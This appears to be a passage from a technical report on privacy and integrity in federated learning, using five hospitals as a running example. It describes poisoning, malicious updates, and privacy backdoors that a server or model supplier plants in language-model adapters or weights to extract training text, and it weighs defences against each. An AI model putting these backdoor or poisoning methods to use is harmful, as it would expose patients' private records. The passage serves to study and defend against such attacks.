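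Both systems produce statistics rather than train a shared model, so they are not evidence that robust aggregation works inside enclaves at this scale. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to soon use the technique to train Gboard's models.

### When enclaves leak

Enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the physical or technical traces of a computation, such as its timing or pattern of memory use, without reading the protected data directly. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover such vulnerabilities, and say they expect more. This is a problem for federated learning because the enclave is supposed to keep out the machine's owner, who has the best opportunity to observe these traces. An article in ACM Queue also warns that training on pooled data inside an enclave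 places significant trust in the hardware.

Google's design from May 2026 therefore adds cryptography inside the enclave. Each phone sends one encrypted message. The server adds the messages while they are still encrypted, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise added. Individual data never appear unencrypted on the server, even inside the enclave, so a side-channel attack would reveal much less. Google plans to use the system to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android safety service, works on people's phones. *SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes another combination of enclaves and cryptography for federated learning.

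The extra protection makes integrity harder to ensure. A program with access to individual updates can compute their median, but one with access only to an encrypted total cannot, and the server in ordinary secure aggregation has the same limitation. Google's design computes only sums, though Gascón and Raykova say they are exploring other computations. To use it for training with potentially malicious participants, Google would have to add size proofs or something similar.

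### What the argument proves

The three-step argument proves an impossibility only if secure aggregation means that nobody may compute anything except one total. In that case, no rule can distinguish an honest set of updates from a poisoned set with the same total. Without that restriction, a computation can use individual updates, as robust aggregation requires, while no person or organisation can see them, as privacy requires.

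These designs require extra computation. Participants no longer have to trust a server with their updates, but each design requires them to trust something else.

| Design | What privacy relies on | What integrity relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with size proofs | Enough participants not colluding | Small malicious updates doing little harm |
| FedGT | A sum over a few participants hiding each of them | The group tests finding the attackers |
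| Giskard | Fewer than a quarter malicious, and the noise | Fewer than a quarter malicious |
| RAIN | Two servers not colluding | Representative public examples |
| Median in an enclave | The hardware and the published code | The hardware, the code and an honest majority |

For the five hospitals, computing a median inside an enclave looks most practical. They are few enough to inspect the code together, and they could have a contractor run the machine so that no member can attack it. If they consider side channels too great a risk, they could run the computation among themselves. Training would then be slower, they would have fewer rules to choose from, and two members could conspire to read the other three's updates.

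## When privacy helps integrity and when it harms it

Hiding the updates does not stop the finished model from leaking training data, so the five hospitals may also want differential privacy. How its noise affects integrity depends on whether the participants trust the server. A trusted server can combine everyone's data first and add noise once. Statisticians have proved that, in this setting, privacy and resistance to corrupted data are closely related, and for simple estimates nearly equivalent. If the participants don't trust the server, each must add noise before sending anything, which can make a malicious update hard to detect. Researchers in federated learning have proved that privacy and resistance to corrupted data conflict in this setting.

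### Why a private estimate resists tampering

Statisticians call an estimate robust if changing several records cannot move it far. Differential privacy provides some robustness automatically because, when δ = 0, changing k records multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most e^(kε) (the group privacy rule).

Suppose a server estimates the average length of stay from 10,000 patient records with ε = 0.1, and on honest data the estimate is wrong by more than half a day only 1 percent of the time. If an attacker changes k = 10 records, kε is 1, so the chance of such an error rises by a factor of at most e, to 2.7 percent. In general, an ε-private estimate resists changes to about 1/ε records. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the equivalent result for statistical tests, where the share of corrupted records that a test can tolerate is proportional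 to 1/(nε) for n records.

With 50 changed records, the multiplier is 148 and the limit on the chance of failure exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. An estimate that fails less often on honest data can withstand more changed records. If it fails once in a million times, 100 changed records raise the chance of failure to at most 2.2 percent. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, credit Georgiev and Hopkins with observing that private algorithms with a sufficiently small chance of failure can resist corruption of a constant share of the data.

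This guarantee protects only against a few bad records. If hospital E holds 2,000 of the 10,000 records and falsifies them all, kε is 200, which is too large for the guarantee to provide any meaningful protection.

### Turning a robust estimate into a private one

Robustness does not automatically provide privacy. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gives two reasons, both of which apply to the median. First, privacy must hold for every possible dataset, whereas robust statistics assumes reasonably well-behaved data. If 50 patients stayed for 1 day and 51 stayed for 30, the median is 30 days, but changing one record can make it 1. Second, privacy must protect ordinary patients as well as outliers, and the median of an odd number of records is always some patient's exact value.

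Asi and colleagues found a general way to convert a robust algorithm into a private one:

1. For each possible result, count how many records would have to change for the robust algorithm to produce it.
2. Give a result that needs k changes a weight of e^(−kε/2).
3. Choose a result at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Suppose seven patients stayed for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days, the robust algorithm computes the median, and the result must be a whole number from 1 to 30. At ε = 2, the method gives these probabilities.

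| Result | Records that must change | Probability of each result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0 | 39.6% |
| 3 or 5 days | 1 | 14.6% |
| 2 or 6 days | 2 | 5.4% |
| 1 or 7 days | 3 | 2.0% |
| 8 to 30 days | 4 | 0.7% |

This is private because changing one patient's record changes every count by at most one. Each weight and the sum of the weights then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

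Accuracy is poor with seven patients but improves quickly with more. With 100 patients at each length of stay, moving the median to 5 days takes about 50 changes. Even at ε = 0.5, a result of 5 then has a weight of only about four in a million, so the method almost always returns 4.

The more changes to its data a robust algorithm can withstand, the less likely its private version is to return a bad result. Asi and colleagues proved that, for estimates of one or a few numbers, the best possible error under ε-differential privacy is essentially the same as the best possible error when an attacker can change about 1/ε records.

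### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence weakens when the result consists of many numbers, such as a model's parameters. In the table, the 23 results between 8 and 30 days are each unlikely, but their combined probability is almost 17 percent. The number of wrong results grows exponentially with the number of parameters d, so keeping their combined probability low requires each to be far less likely. To achieve this, the original algorithm has to withstand changes to about d/ε records, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, that means 10 records for one parameter but all 10,000 for a thousand parameters, and no algorithm can withstand changes to every record.

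The general method also isn't guaranteed to be fast, because counting the necessary changes may require searching an enormous number of possible datasets. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same conversion and found efficient versions for some important problems, such as estimating the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. These versions replace the search with an easier optimisation problem.

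Privacy requires relatively few extra records in their results. To estimate a mean of d numbers with an error of α, their algorithm needs on the order of d/α² records for accuracy and d/(αε) for privacy, plus a usually smaller number that depends on how far from zero the mean could be. For d = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first two terms are 10,000 and 1,000 records. The algorithm also tolerates a small constant share of corrupted records, which adds an error roughly proportional to that share. For covariance, the number of records grows with d², compared with d^3.5 for the best earlier efficient method that was both private and robust, a difference of a factor of 1,000 at d = 100.

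*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) applies conversions in both directions to a wider set of statistical problems. But estimating a mean is much simpler than training a neural network. All these algorithms also read the raw records, so they require a server that the participants trust.

### How noise hides a malicious update

Suppose 100 participants train a model and 20 of them are malicious. The honest participants' updates to one parameter average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the attackers all send −4. Without added noise, the server can easily recognise the malicious updates, and the median falls only from 1 to about 0.97.

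Now suppose the participants don't trust the server, so each honest one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. The −4 no longer stands out, because about 13 of the 80 honest updates are lower. The median falls to about −0.6, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

Adding participants would not solve this. With 10,000 participants, the standard deviation of the noise in the honest average falls from 0.56 to 0.06, because independent noise cancels. But if a fifth of the participants are malicious, the median is still about −0.6, because the attackers coordinate and their errors do not cancel.

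### The 2021 claim of incompatibility

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* as the first theoretical study of combining the two. They conclude that the usual methods for privacy and robustness are incompatible for large models. Their argument uses a known test for robust aggregation rules. A rule is guaranteed to work if the spread of the honest updates, divided by the length of the true gradient, is below a limit that depends on the rule and the share of attackers.

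Noise in d parameters adds a spread proportional to √d/(bε), where b is the number of records in each participant's batch. Passing the test requires either a batch that grows with √d or a malicious share that shrinks as √d grows. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, √d is about 5,060, and Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that each batch would need more than 5,000 records.

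Guerraoui and colleagues also ran experiments on a model with only 69 parameters that detected phishing websites, using 11 participants, five of them malicious. With batches of 50, training worked under either privacy noise or an attack but clearly suffered when the two were combined, whereas batches of 500 were large enough for it to work under both. They therefore described the problem as a practical antagonism, not a strict impossibility.

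The test is the weak point in the theoretical argument, since every rule that passes it works, but one that fails it may work too. In 2023, four of the five researchers and Youssef Allouah replaced the test with a direct analysis of the error. Their paper, *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), confirmed the conflict but found that it need not grow with the size of the model.

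### The price of having both

Consider n participants with m records each, f of them malicious, and a model with d parameters. The server is honest-but-curious, so each participant must make its own messages (ε, δ)-differentially private for every record. Let G measure how much the honest participants' gradients differ from one another. Allouah and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error of any such training method is at least on the order of

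d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where error means how far the model's loss on the honest participants' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. The bound ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

- **Privacy:** d/(ε²nm²) is the cost of the noise when everyone is honest. Each parameter needs noise, and averaging over n participants cancels some of it.
- **Privacy and robustness together:** (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) is the additional damage that attackers can do under cover of the noise. It does not shrink as the federation grows if the malicious share stays the same.
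- **Robustness:** (f/n) · G² is the cost of being unable to distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data. It remains even without noise.

The ratio of the joint term to the privacy term in the error bound is f/d. With f = 20 attackers and d = 100,000 parameters, the joint term is 0.02 percent of the privacy term. The median has a far worse proven bound because its joint term has an extra factor of d, which makes the ratio f. The table compares the bounds for 100 participants with 1,000 records each, 20 attackers, 100,000 parameters, ε = 0.1 and G = 1.

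| Source of error | Best possible rule | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Privacy and robustness together | 0.00002 | 2 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | At least 0.2 |

These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the median's 2 is an upper bound. But the earlier example shows that an attack can cause an error of about that size. The attackers shifted the median by about 1.6, which gives a squared error of 2.5, about eight times the 0.31 that noise alone contributes to the honest average. They could do the same to every parameter, so the total error would grow with d.

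SMEA, the rule that Allouah and colleagues used, avoids this by considering all parameters together, rather than separately as the median does. If a model has 10,000 parameters and the attackers send −4 for every one, each value is 5 below the honest centre. The noise is independent in each parameter, so the honest updates have a standard deviation of only about 5 along the direction of the attack. The attackers' shifts all point the same way and combine to a distance of 5 × √10,000 = 500.

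SMEA takes every possible group of n − f participants, measures each group's greatest spread in any direction, and averages the group for which that spread is smallest. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups, so nobody could use the rule at that scale.

The theorem also has a condition on ε that seems to exclude almost every practical system:

ε ≤ 1 / (4√(2n · ln(m + 1)))

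For 100 participants with 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.007, roughly 1/150 of the smallest ε among Gboard's models. Only the proof for the error added by privacy alone needs this condition, and Allouah and colleagues add that a different proof would remove it but give a slightly weaker bound. The proof for the error added by combining privacy with integrity requires ε < 1 and a suitably small δ. That error is therefore unavoidable at ε = 0.5, but the theorem does not show this for ε = 3.42, which Google eventually reached for its Spanish keyboard model.

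In practice, attackers hiding in the noise should be a minor problem for a large model if the server has a good rule that is fast enough to run. The noise itself and the differences between participants are likely to do more harm. The m² in the bound applies only to protecting single records, so hiding a participant's whole dataset would reduce accuracy more.

The guarantee for the training method that achieves this bound assumes that every record's gradient has a limited length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption fails even for simple quadratic problems. The paper proves convergence without it for a new method that also uses local noise and robust aggregation, but tests the method only on handwritten digits.

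### Noise and performance on new data

The three-part bound concerns error on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They found that a little noise can widen this gap, while a lot of noise narrows it.

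Their explanation combines tampering with membership inference. The attackers study the honest updates to infer whether a certain record is in the training data, then choose their malicious updates accordingly. This makes the model depend heavily on that record, so it generalises worse. When privacy is weak, the inference succeeds, and the extra noise lets the attackers send more extreme updates undetected. The inference fails under strong privacy, and the gap shrinks towards zero. The switch between the two cases happens when ε is on the order of √ln(1/δ), which is about 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

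Experiments with seven participants, including one to three attackers, showed the same rise and fall. A model trained with strong noise may still be poor, since a model that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on old and new data. Boudou and colleagues also note that privacy in practical systems is usually weak enough that added noise does harm.

### CafCor: noise that mostly cancels

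In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) reduced the noise without requiring a trusted server. In their method, CafCor, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random seed in one encrypted exchange before training. In every round, the pair uses the seed to generate the same Gaussian noise, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each participant also adds a little independent noise.

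CafCor's noise resembles the masks in secure aggregation, which hide individual updates completely, but it is limited enough that the server can still compare updates and reject suspicious ones. Each update carries about as much noise as local differential privacy would require, but most of it cancels when the server averages the honest updates.

The server must follow the protocol, and fewer than half of the participants may be malicious. The privacy guarantee holds even if every malicious participant gives the server its seeds, but the server can then subtract the noise generated from those seeds. Accuracy suffers because malicious participants can withhold the noise that would cancel their partners' share. An honest hospital that loses its connection would cause a similar problem.

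The table shows the main privacy-related error in a large model, relative to the same error with a trusted server and no attack. The values omit constants and apply when the goal is to hide each participant's whole dataset.

| Who adds the noise | Error grows with | 100 participants, 10 malicious | 5 hospitals, 1 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 | 1 |
| Participants, using CafCor | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 11 | 2 |
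| Participants, independently | d/(nε²) | 100 | 5 |

CafCor also replaces SMEA with CAF, a rule fast enough to use. CAF starts by giving every update the same weight. It then finds the direction in which the updates are most spread out, reduces the weight of those furthest from the average in that direction, and repeats this at most 2f times. It returns the weighted average from the pass with the smallest spread.

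In experiments with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 percent on images of clothing. This matched the accuracy of training with a trusted server and no attackers, whereas ordinary training with local noise reached about 30 percent at most. When the attackers also shared their seeds with the server, accuracy fell by 8 percent on the digits and barely changed on clothing.

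These experiments are weak evidence about strong privacy. ε ranged from 26.4 to 39.6. Even at 26.4, e^ε is about 290 billion, so the formula for membership inference does not rule out an attack that identifies every member with a false positive rate of one in a billion. All honest participants also had similar data, which makes attackers easier to recognise.

### What a trusted server changes

In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (November 2026) analyzed how much error results from combining robustness with privacy for each participant's whole dataset when participants trust the server. They proved that f attackers among n participants multiply the unavoidable privacy error by only about 1 + f/n, which is less than 1.5 because f is below n/2. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, their algorithm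 achieves this up to constant factors, with a separate error term for differences between participants. The conflict between privacy and robustness therefore almost disappears when the server can add the noise after aggregation, as the statistical results suggest.

The algorithm uses the trimmed mean. Before aggregating, the server mixes each update with the previous round's result, which already contains noise. This mixing reduces each participant's influence on the new result, so the server needs less noise to hide it.

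Xiang and colleagues tested the algorithm with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each participant had images from only two of the ten classes. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean did better than the median, several other rules and CafCor, although CafCor also protects participants from the server, which makes that comparison uneven. In the CafCor experiments, by contrast, CAF did much better than the trimmed mean, even under central differential privacy. But those experiments protected single records and had far fewer participants, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

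The five hospitals could get the benefits of a trusted server from an enclave that adds the noise after aggregation, but the median would then no longer be the obvious choice. If one patient's notes can change a hospital's update by at most 0.01 in some parameter, they can change the median by as much as 0.01. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of the five updates can change by only a third as much, so it needs a third of the noise. However, it protects against only one malicious hospital, while the median protects against two.

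## How tampering, and defences against it, can expose data

A hospital may tamper with training, and damage the model, in order to obtain its partners' data. Computer security has an old rule that there is no privacy without integrity. For example, someone who can alter an encrypted message can sometimes decrypt it by observing how the recipient reacts. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a similar danger exists in machine learning. The tampering can come from a participant, the server, or whoever supplied the initial model.

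### Poisoned data that make a record stand out

Poisoning means adding harmful records to the training data. Suppose an attacker uses it to find out whether hospital A's data included a certain patient's record. The attacker needs the record's presence in hospital A's data to change the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of the record would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not hospital A had contributed it.

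Suppose, for example, that a program diagnoses each patient by a majority vote of the five most similar records. An attacker adds false records so that, for the target patient, two of the five votes are for the right diagnosis and three are for a wrong one. If the patient's real record is also in the data, it replaces one of the wrong votes and the program gets the diagnosis right. Anyone who can query the program can then tell whether the record is there by checking whether the diagnosis is right.

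Neural networks rarely have such exact ties, but a few mislabelled copies of a record have a similar effect. They teach the model the wrong label, so the real record becomes an outlier that strongly influences the model. Before poisoning, models gave the right label for one photograph of a ship a probability of at least 99.98 percent, whether or not they had trained on it. After poisoning, the probability was between 0.4 and 28.5 percent for models that had trained on the photograph and at most 2.4 percent for the others.

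| What the attacker wanted | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified, at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 7% | 59% |
| The same, when the attacker supplies half of all the data and has no particular target | 9% | 16% |
| Median number of guesses to find a secret six-digit number | 9,018 | 230 |

The first result needed only eight false records per target, in a training set of 25,000 images. The last result is for a language model, and the attacker also chose the text before the secret number, which a real attacker often could not do.

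Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Among the 5 percent of images that were hardest to identify, the true positive rate rose from 0.1 percent to 43 percent, while the rate for the most exposed images hardly changed. An ordinary record therefore doesn't protect a patient if someone in the federation is targeting that record.

Secure multi-party computation does not prevent this attack, because an attacker can follow the protocol exactly and still choose harmful inputs. The data leaks through the trained model, which the protocol is supposed to produce.

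Differential privacy limits the attack, because its guarantee for the target record holds even if all the other records are poisoned. Ignoring δ, a true positive rate of 59 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent is possible only if e^ε is at least 590, so any guarantee with ε below about 6.4 would have ruled out this result.

### Malicious updates from a curious participant

Any participant can try to reconstruct the others' data from changes in the shared model. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, studied a participant who also sends malicious updates to make this easier.

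This attacker works alone and sees nobody else's data or updates, but knows the model, the number of participants and the batch size. The attacker may rejoin under another name if the server excludes them. The server is honest and can use robust aggregation, and the other participants can add noise. Encrypting the other participants' updates would not help, because the attacker needs only the shared model that everyone receives.

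Sabotage could help an attacker recover data because gradients tend to reveal more when a model is poorly trained. Yue and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error. The limit rises as training progresses, but the error need not rise with it. The claim therefore depends on their experiments, which used ten participants and small images of handwritten digits and clothing.

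Without defences, all three kinds of malicious update tested made the reconstructions more accurate. The most effective kind reversed the direction of the attacker's update, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on digits from 81.4 to 48.1 percent, which partners in a real system would probably notice.

The defences had mixed effects. DnC and FreqFed in the table are rules that filter out suspicious updates.

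| Defence | Effect on reconstruction, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| Noise from each participant | Often easier in the first 20 rounds, sometimes harder later |
| Krum, median, DnC or FreqFed, against an attacker who only watches | Easier |
| Median, against reversed updates | Harder on clothing |
| DnC, against reversed updates | Easier in some cases |
| Krum and noise together, against malicious updates | Easier |

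In some cases, a wrongly applied defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 percent. Krum is the clearest example of how this can happen, because under Krum the change in the shared model reflects only one participant's data, whereas an average mixes the data of all ten. Robust rules can also slow learning. When the attacker only watched, Krum reduced accuracy on digits from 82.0 to 59.2 percent.

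The figure of 10 to 15 percent is weak evidence about how much private information escaped. Yue and colleagues measured the typical difference between the true and reconstructed pixels. After ten rounds without defences, it was 0.25 to 0.29 for digits and 0.32 to 0.39 for clothing. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a plain grey image of average brightness would differ by about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothing. On that scale, the attacker did little better than a blank guess, and could reduce the difference by producing a more typical digit without learning anything about a particular one. This may also be why noise sometimes seemed to help the attacker, since differential privacy does not stop anyone from guessing what a typical digit looks like.

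The more serious problem for the five hospitals is that Krum would reveal another hospital's update to a curious hospital E in most rounds, though E may not know whose it is.

### A server that alters the model

Large batches give participants some protection from an honest-but-curious server, but a malicious server can undo this protection by choosing the parameters it sends out. If only one record in a batch activates a unit of a linear layer, the server can recover that record exactly, so it tries to make each unit respond to a different record.

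*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to language models. In the attack, the server hides storage units in an adapter that participants train along with the model. Each unit is meant to respond to one text and to change only once during a participant's training. Otherwise, Adam and AdamW, the usual methods for fine-tuning, would scramble what the unit had stored, because they blend information from successive steps.

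In a test with ten participants, each holding 800 texts, and an adapter with 2,000 storage units, the attack reportedly recovered 59 to 79 percent of the targeted participant's texts, although one result in the paper's full table is 53 percent. On questions about electronic medical records, it recovered 69 to 80 percent.

The recovered text was nearly perfect when training used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, many words were wrong, but names, dates and places often survived, which could be the most sensitive parts of a patient's note. The server needs similar text beforehand to set up the units. When it had only general questions and answers and the target held medical questions and answers written for the public, it recovered 25 percent of the texts with plain gradient descent and 47 percent with AdamW.

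Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. The server sent the targeted hospital the working adapter and sent the others a version whose storage units almost never responded, so the sum of the updates contained stored text from only one hospital. The cryptography worked as designed, but it relies on all participants receiving the same model.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the adapter cannot affect the model's performance, because it adds the same number to every entry of a token's vector, and the next step, layer normalisation, removes that number by subtracting the average. But if the storage units could not affect the loss, their gradients would be zero and training would never write anything into them, so the cancellation must have been imperfect in the experiments. Qwen 2 and Llama 3.2, two of the four models tested, use a form of normalisation that does not subtract the average.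 There is still some support for the claim that the adapter has little effect in practice, because GPT-2's accuracy with and without the attack differed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The hospitals could check the storage layer for the attack's repeated rows of weights and unusual starting values, although an attacker could try to disguise them. They could also compare fingerprints of the models they receive before each round, which would expose a server that had sent one of them a different model. If the server sent everyone the same tampered adapter, the fingerprints would match. The server could still recover texts from the sum, but would not know which hospital each one came from.

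### A supplier that plants a trap in the weights

Even if the hospitals' server is honest, they might start from a pretrained model that someone else has altered. A malicious supplier has a harder task than a malicious server, because it sees only the finished model, not the updates, and later training steps could overwrite anything an earlier step stored.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes units that work only once. When a training record activates a unit, the gradient writes the record into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, so later records don't overwrite it. Someone who has the finished weights can then read the record from them. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from fine-tuned image and text models.

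The attack could be noticeable, because the altered models were less accurate than the originals and units that failed to switch off could ruin the training. Feng and Tramèr reported results from runs where the training was not ruined, and noted that a victim would probably retry after a failed run.

A simpler trap lets anyone who can query the finished model find out whether a chosen record was in the training data. One unit responds only to that record, so its weights change only if training includes the record. Membership inference was perfect without differential privacy, and with it the attacker's success came close to the proven limit.

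The trap removes a safety margin that developers often rely on, though the guarantee of differential privacy still holds. Many developers accept a large ε because known attacks on ordinary models reveal much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr conclude that values above 8 are unsafe if the supplier might be malicious. Their experiment on this point used small image models with most of the weights frozen, so it doesn't show how easily a supplier could do the same to a large language model. But a hospital that doesn't trust its supplier should choose an ε whose worst case it could accept.

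*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper by Wen and colleagues with the same main title, describes altered models that strengthen ordinary membership inference. It recommends that developers publish checksums (short fingerprints of a file). A checksum would expose a tampered copy that someone else uploaded, but not a model that the original developer altered.

### Does training against adversarial inputs increase leakage?

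Integrity also covers a finished model's answers. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly, often in ways people don't notice, to make the model give a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates such inputs and trains the model to answer them correctly.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences of this kind and found that all of them made membership inference easier. They measured the attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeded 50 percent. The defences multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on photographs of faces, 2 on images of clothing and 3.5 on images of everyday objects and animals. For example, multiplying the advantage by 4.5 would raise an attack's accuracy from 55 to 72.5 percent.

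This is probably because these defences make the model give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each training record, which increases that record's influence. They also widened the gap in accuracy between training data and new data. One adversarially trained model was right on 99 percent of its training images and 87 percent of new ones, compared with 100 and 95 percent for an undefended model.

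A different risk is model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face-recognition model's weights to reconstruct what a person in the training data looks like. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* that robust models are more exposed because they rely on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face. Less robust models rely more on faint pixel patterns, which help to identify a person but do not produce a recognisable picture.

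To test whether the choice of features affects reconstruction, researchers reversed adversarial training, deliberately making a model easier to fool. The share of reconstructions that a separate face-recognition model matched to the right person fell from 84 to 6.5 percent. This is good evidence that the choice of features can affect reconstruction, but it does not show that adversarial training makes an ordinary model leak more.

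Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) compared the two directly in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* and found that the answer depended on the measure. The table shows results for one set of faces. The two middle columns show how two face-recognition models scored the same reconstructions; one of these models was itself adversarially trained. The last column gives the distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs under the best attack. A smaller distance means a closer match.

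| Model under attack | Matches, ordinary judge | Matches, adversarially trained judge | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.712 |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.829 |

The ordinary judge and the distance measure suggest that the undefended model leaks most, while the adversarially trained judge suggests the opposite. Each judge may favour reconstructions that contain the features it relies on. People could help settle the question by looking at the pictures.

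Smith and colleagues have stronger evidence that many defences against model inversion were less effective than they had seemed. One defence, NegLS, seemed to limit the attack's success rate to 10.5 percent, but simple changes to the attack's settings raised it to 69.2 percent. When the researchers used stronger attacks and the adversarially trained judge, a formula that predicted leakage from a model's accuracy and robustness also worked fairly well on defences they had not used to fit it.

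These results do not confirm or contradict the 2019 finding, because membership inference and model inversion can give different results on the same model. Torp and colleagues trained a network on photographs with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them. Inversion failed, although anyone who knew the shuffled labels could easily have told which photographs were used in training. This is unsurprising, because each label covered a random mixture of people, so there was no single face to reconstruct.

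### Which guarantees survive tampering

Privacy does not always depend on integrity. Tampering can greatly increase how much a model leaks in practice, but whether it can defeat a privacy guarantee depends on what the guarantee assumes.

| Protection | Tampering it withstands | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise on each hospital's own machine | Poisoned data, malicious updates, an altered model | An attacker who controls the code that adds the noise |
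| Noise added by the server | Poisoned data, malicious updates, an altered pretrained model | A server that leaves out the noise or studies the updates first |
| Secure aggregation | A limited number of colluding participants | A server that sends out different models or fills a round with its own participants |
| Secure multi-party computation | Attempts to read the inputs, within its limits on collusion | Inputs that make the result itself leak |

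If hospital A clips its gradients and adds enough noise before sending anything, its differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the server and the other hospitals do, even if the server sends a model designed to extract data and hospital E poisons all its records. These attacks can raise the leakage to the limit set by ε, but not beyond it. Hospital A must also count the rounds itself, because each one adds to the total privacy loss and a malicious server could keep requesting more.

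Secure aggregation depends on an honest server, particularly if the server chooses the participants. If the server invites hospital A and four participants that it secretly controls, it can subtract those four updates from the total to get hospital A's. A phone user can't easily tell whether the other phones in a round are real, but five hospitals can guard against this attack by agreeing on a fixed list of members, checking each other's cryptographic keys, and refusing to take part in a round with anyone else.

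## Conflicts between keeping a model secret and the other two goals

To stop customers from copying their discharge-summary model's abilities, the five hospitals would have to monitor customers' queries and might also alter the model's answers. Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and altered answers may be wrong. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model together, because participants normally hold the weights, and harder for outsiders to check how the hospitals trained it.

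### Monitoring customers

A single request from a distiller usually looks like anyone else's, so a provider has to look for patterns across many requests. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that uses only the text of the requests:

1. An embedding model turns each request into a vector.
2. The provider collects a window of 1,500 requests, from one account or from many.
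3. It computes the average similarity between requests within the window, between past normal requests, and between the two groups. The score is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. It flags the window if the score is higher than 95 percent of the scores from comparing normal requests with each other.

If all three averages are 0.5, the score is 0. If a distiller's requests have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other but only 0.4 to normal requests, the score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5.

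The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack requests and normal requests, using four published methods of copying a model.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

In one setting, attackers who chose requests closer to normal traffic reduced detection at a 5 percent share from 84 to 70 percent. But the accuracy of their copy of the model also fell, from 76.4 to 67.4 percent.

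The false positive rate would probably be higher than 0.3 percent on real accounts. The normal windows in the test were random samples of different requests from the same source as the detector's reference requests, but a real customer may send similar requests all day. A children's hospital that sent 1,500 notes would look very different from the average customer even if it wasn't copying the model.

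A similar mistake may lie behind an anonymous complaint posted on the forum Hacker News in November 2026. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the user's claim that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and suspected that the alarm was caused by automated tests it ran whenever it changed its AI settings. Nothing in the account is proven, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. But such tests send many similar requests, which is the pattern this kind of detector looks for.

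The detector also needs a clean record of normal traffic. When attackers had sent 5 percent of the reference requests, it flagged 62.7 percent of normal windows. If distillers have been querying a company's model for months, the company can't easily be sure that its records are clean.

### How little logging would be enough?

The hospitals' customers would send patients' notes, so storing every request would create a large new collection of medical records. The detector doesn't use names, answers or times, and it doesn't need the text once it has the embeddings. Storing only the embeddings is not much safer, though, because attackers can often recover short texts from them.

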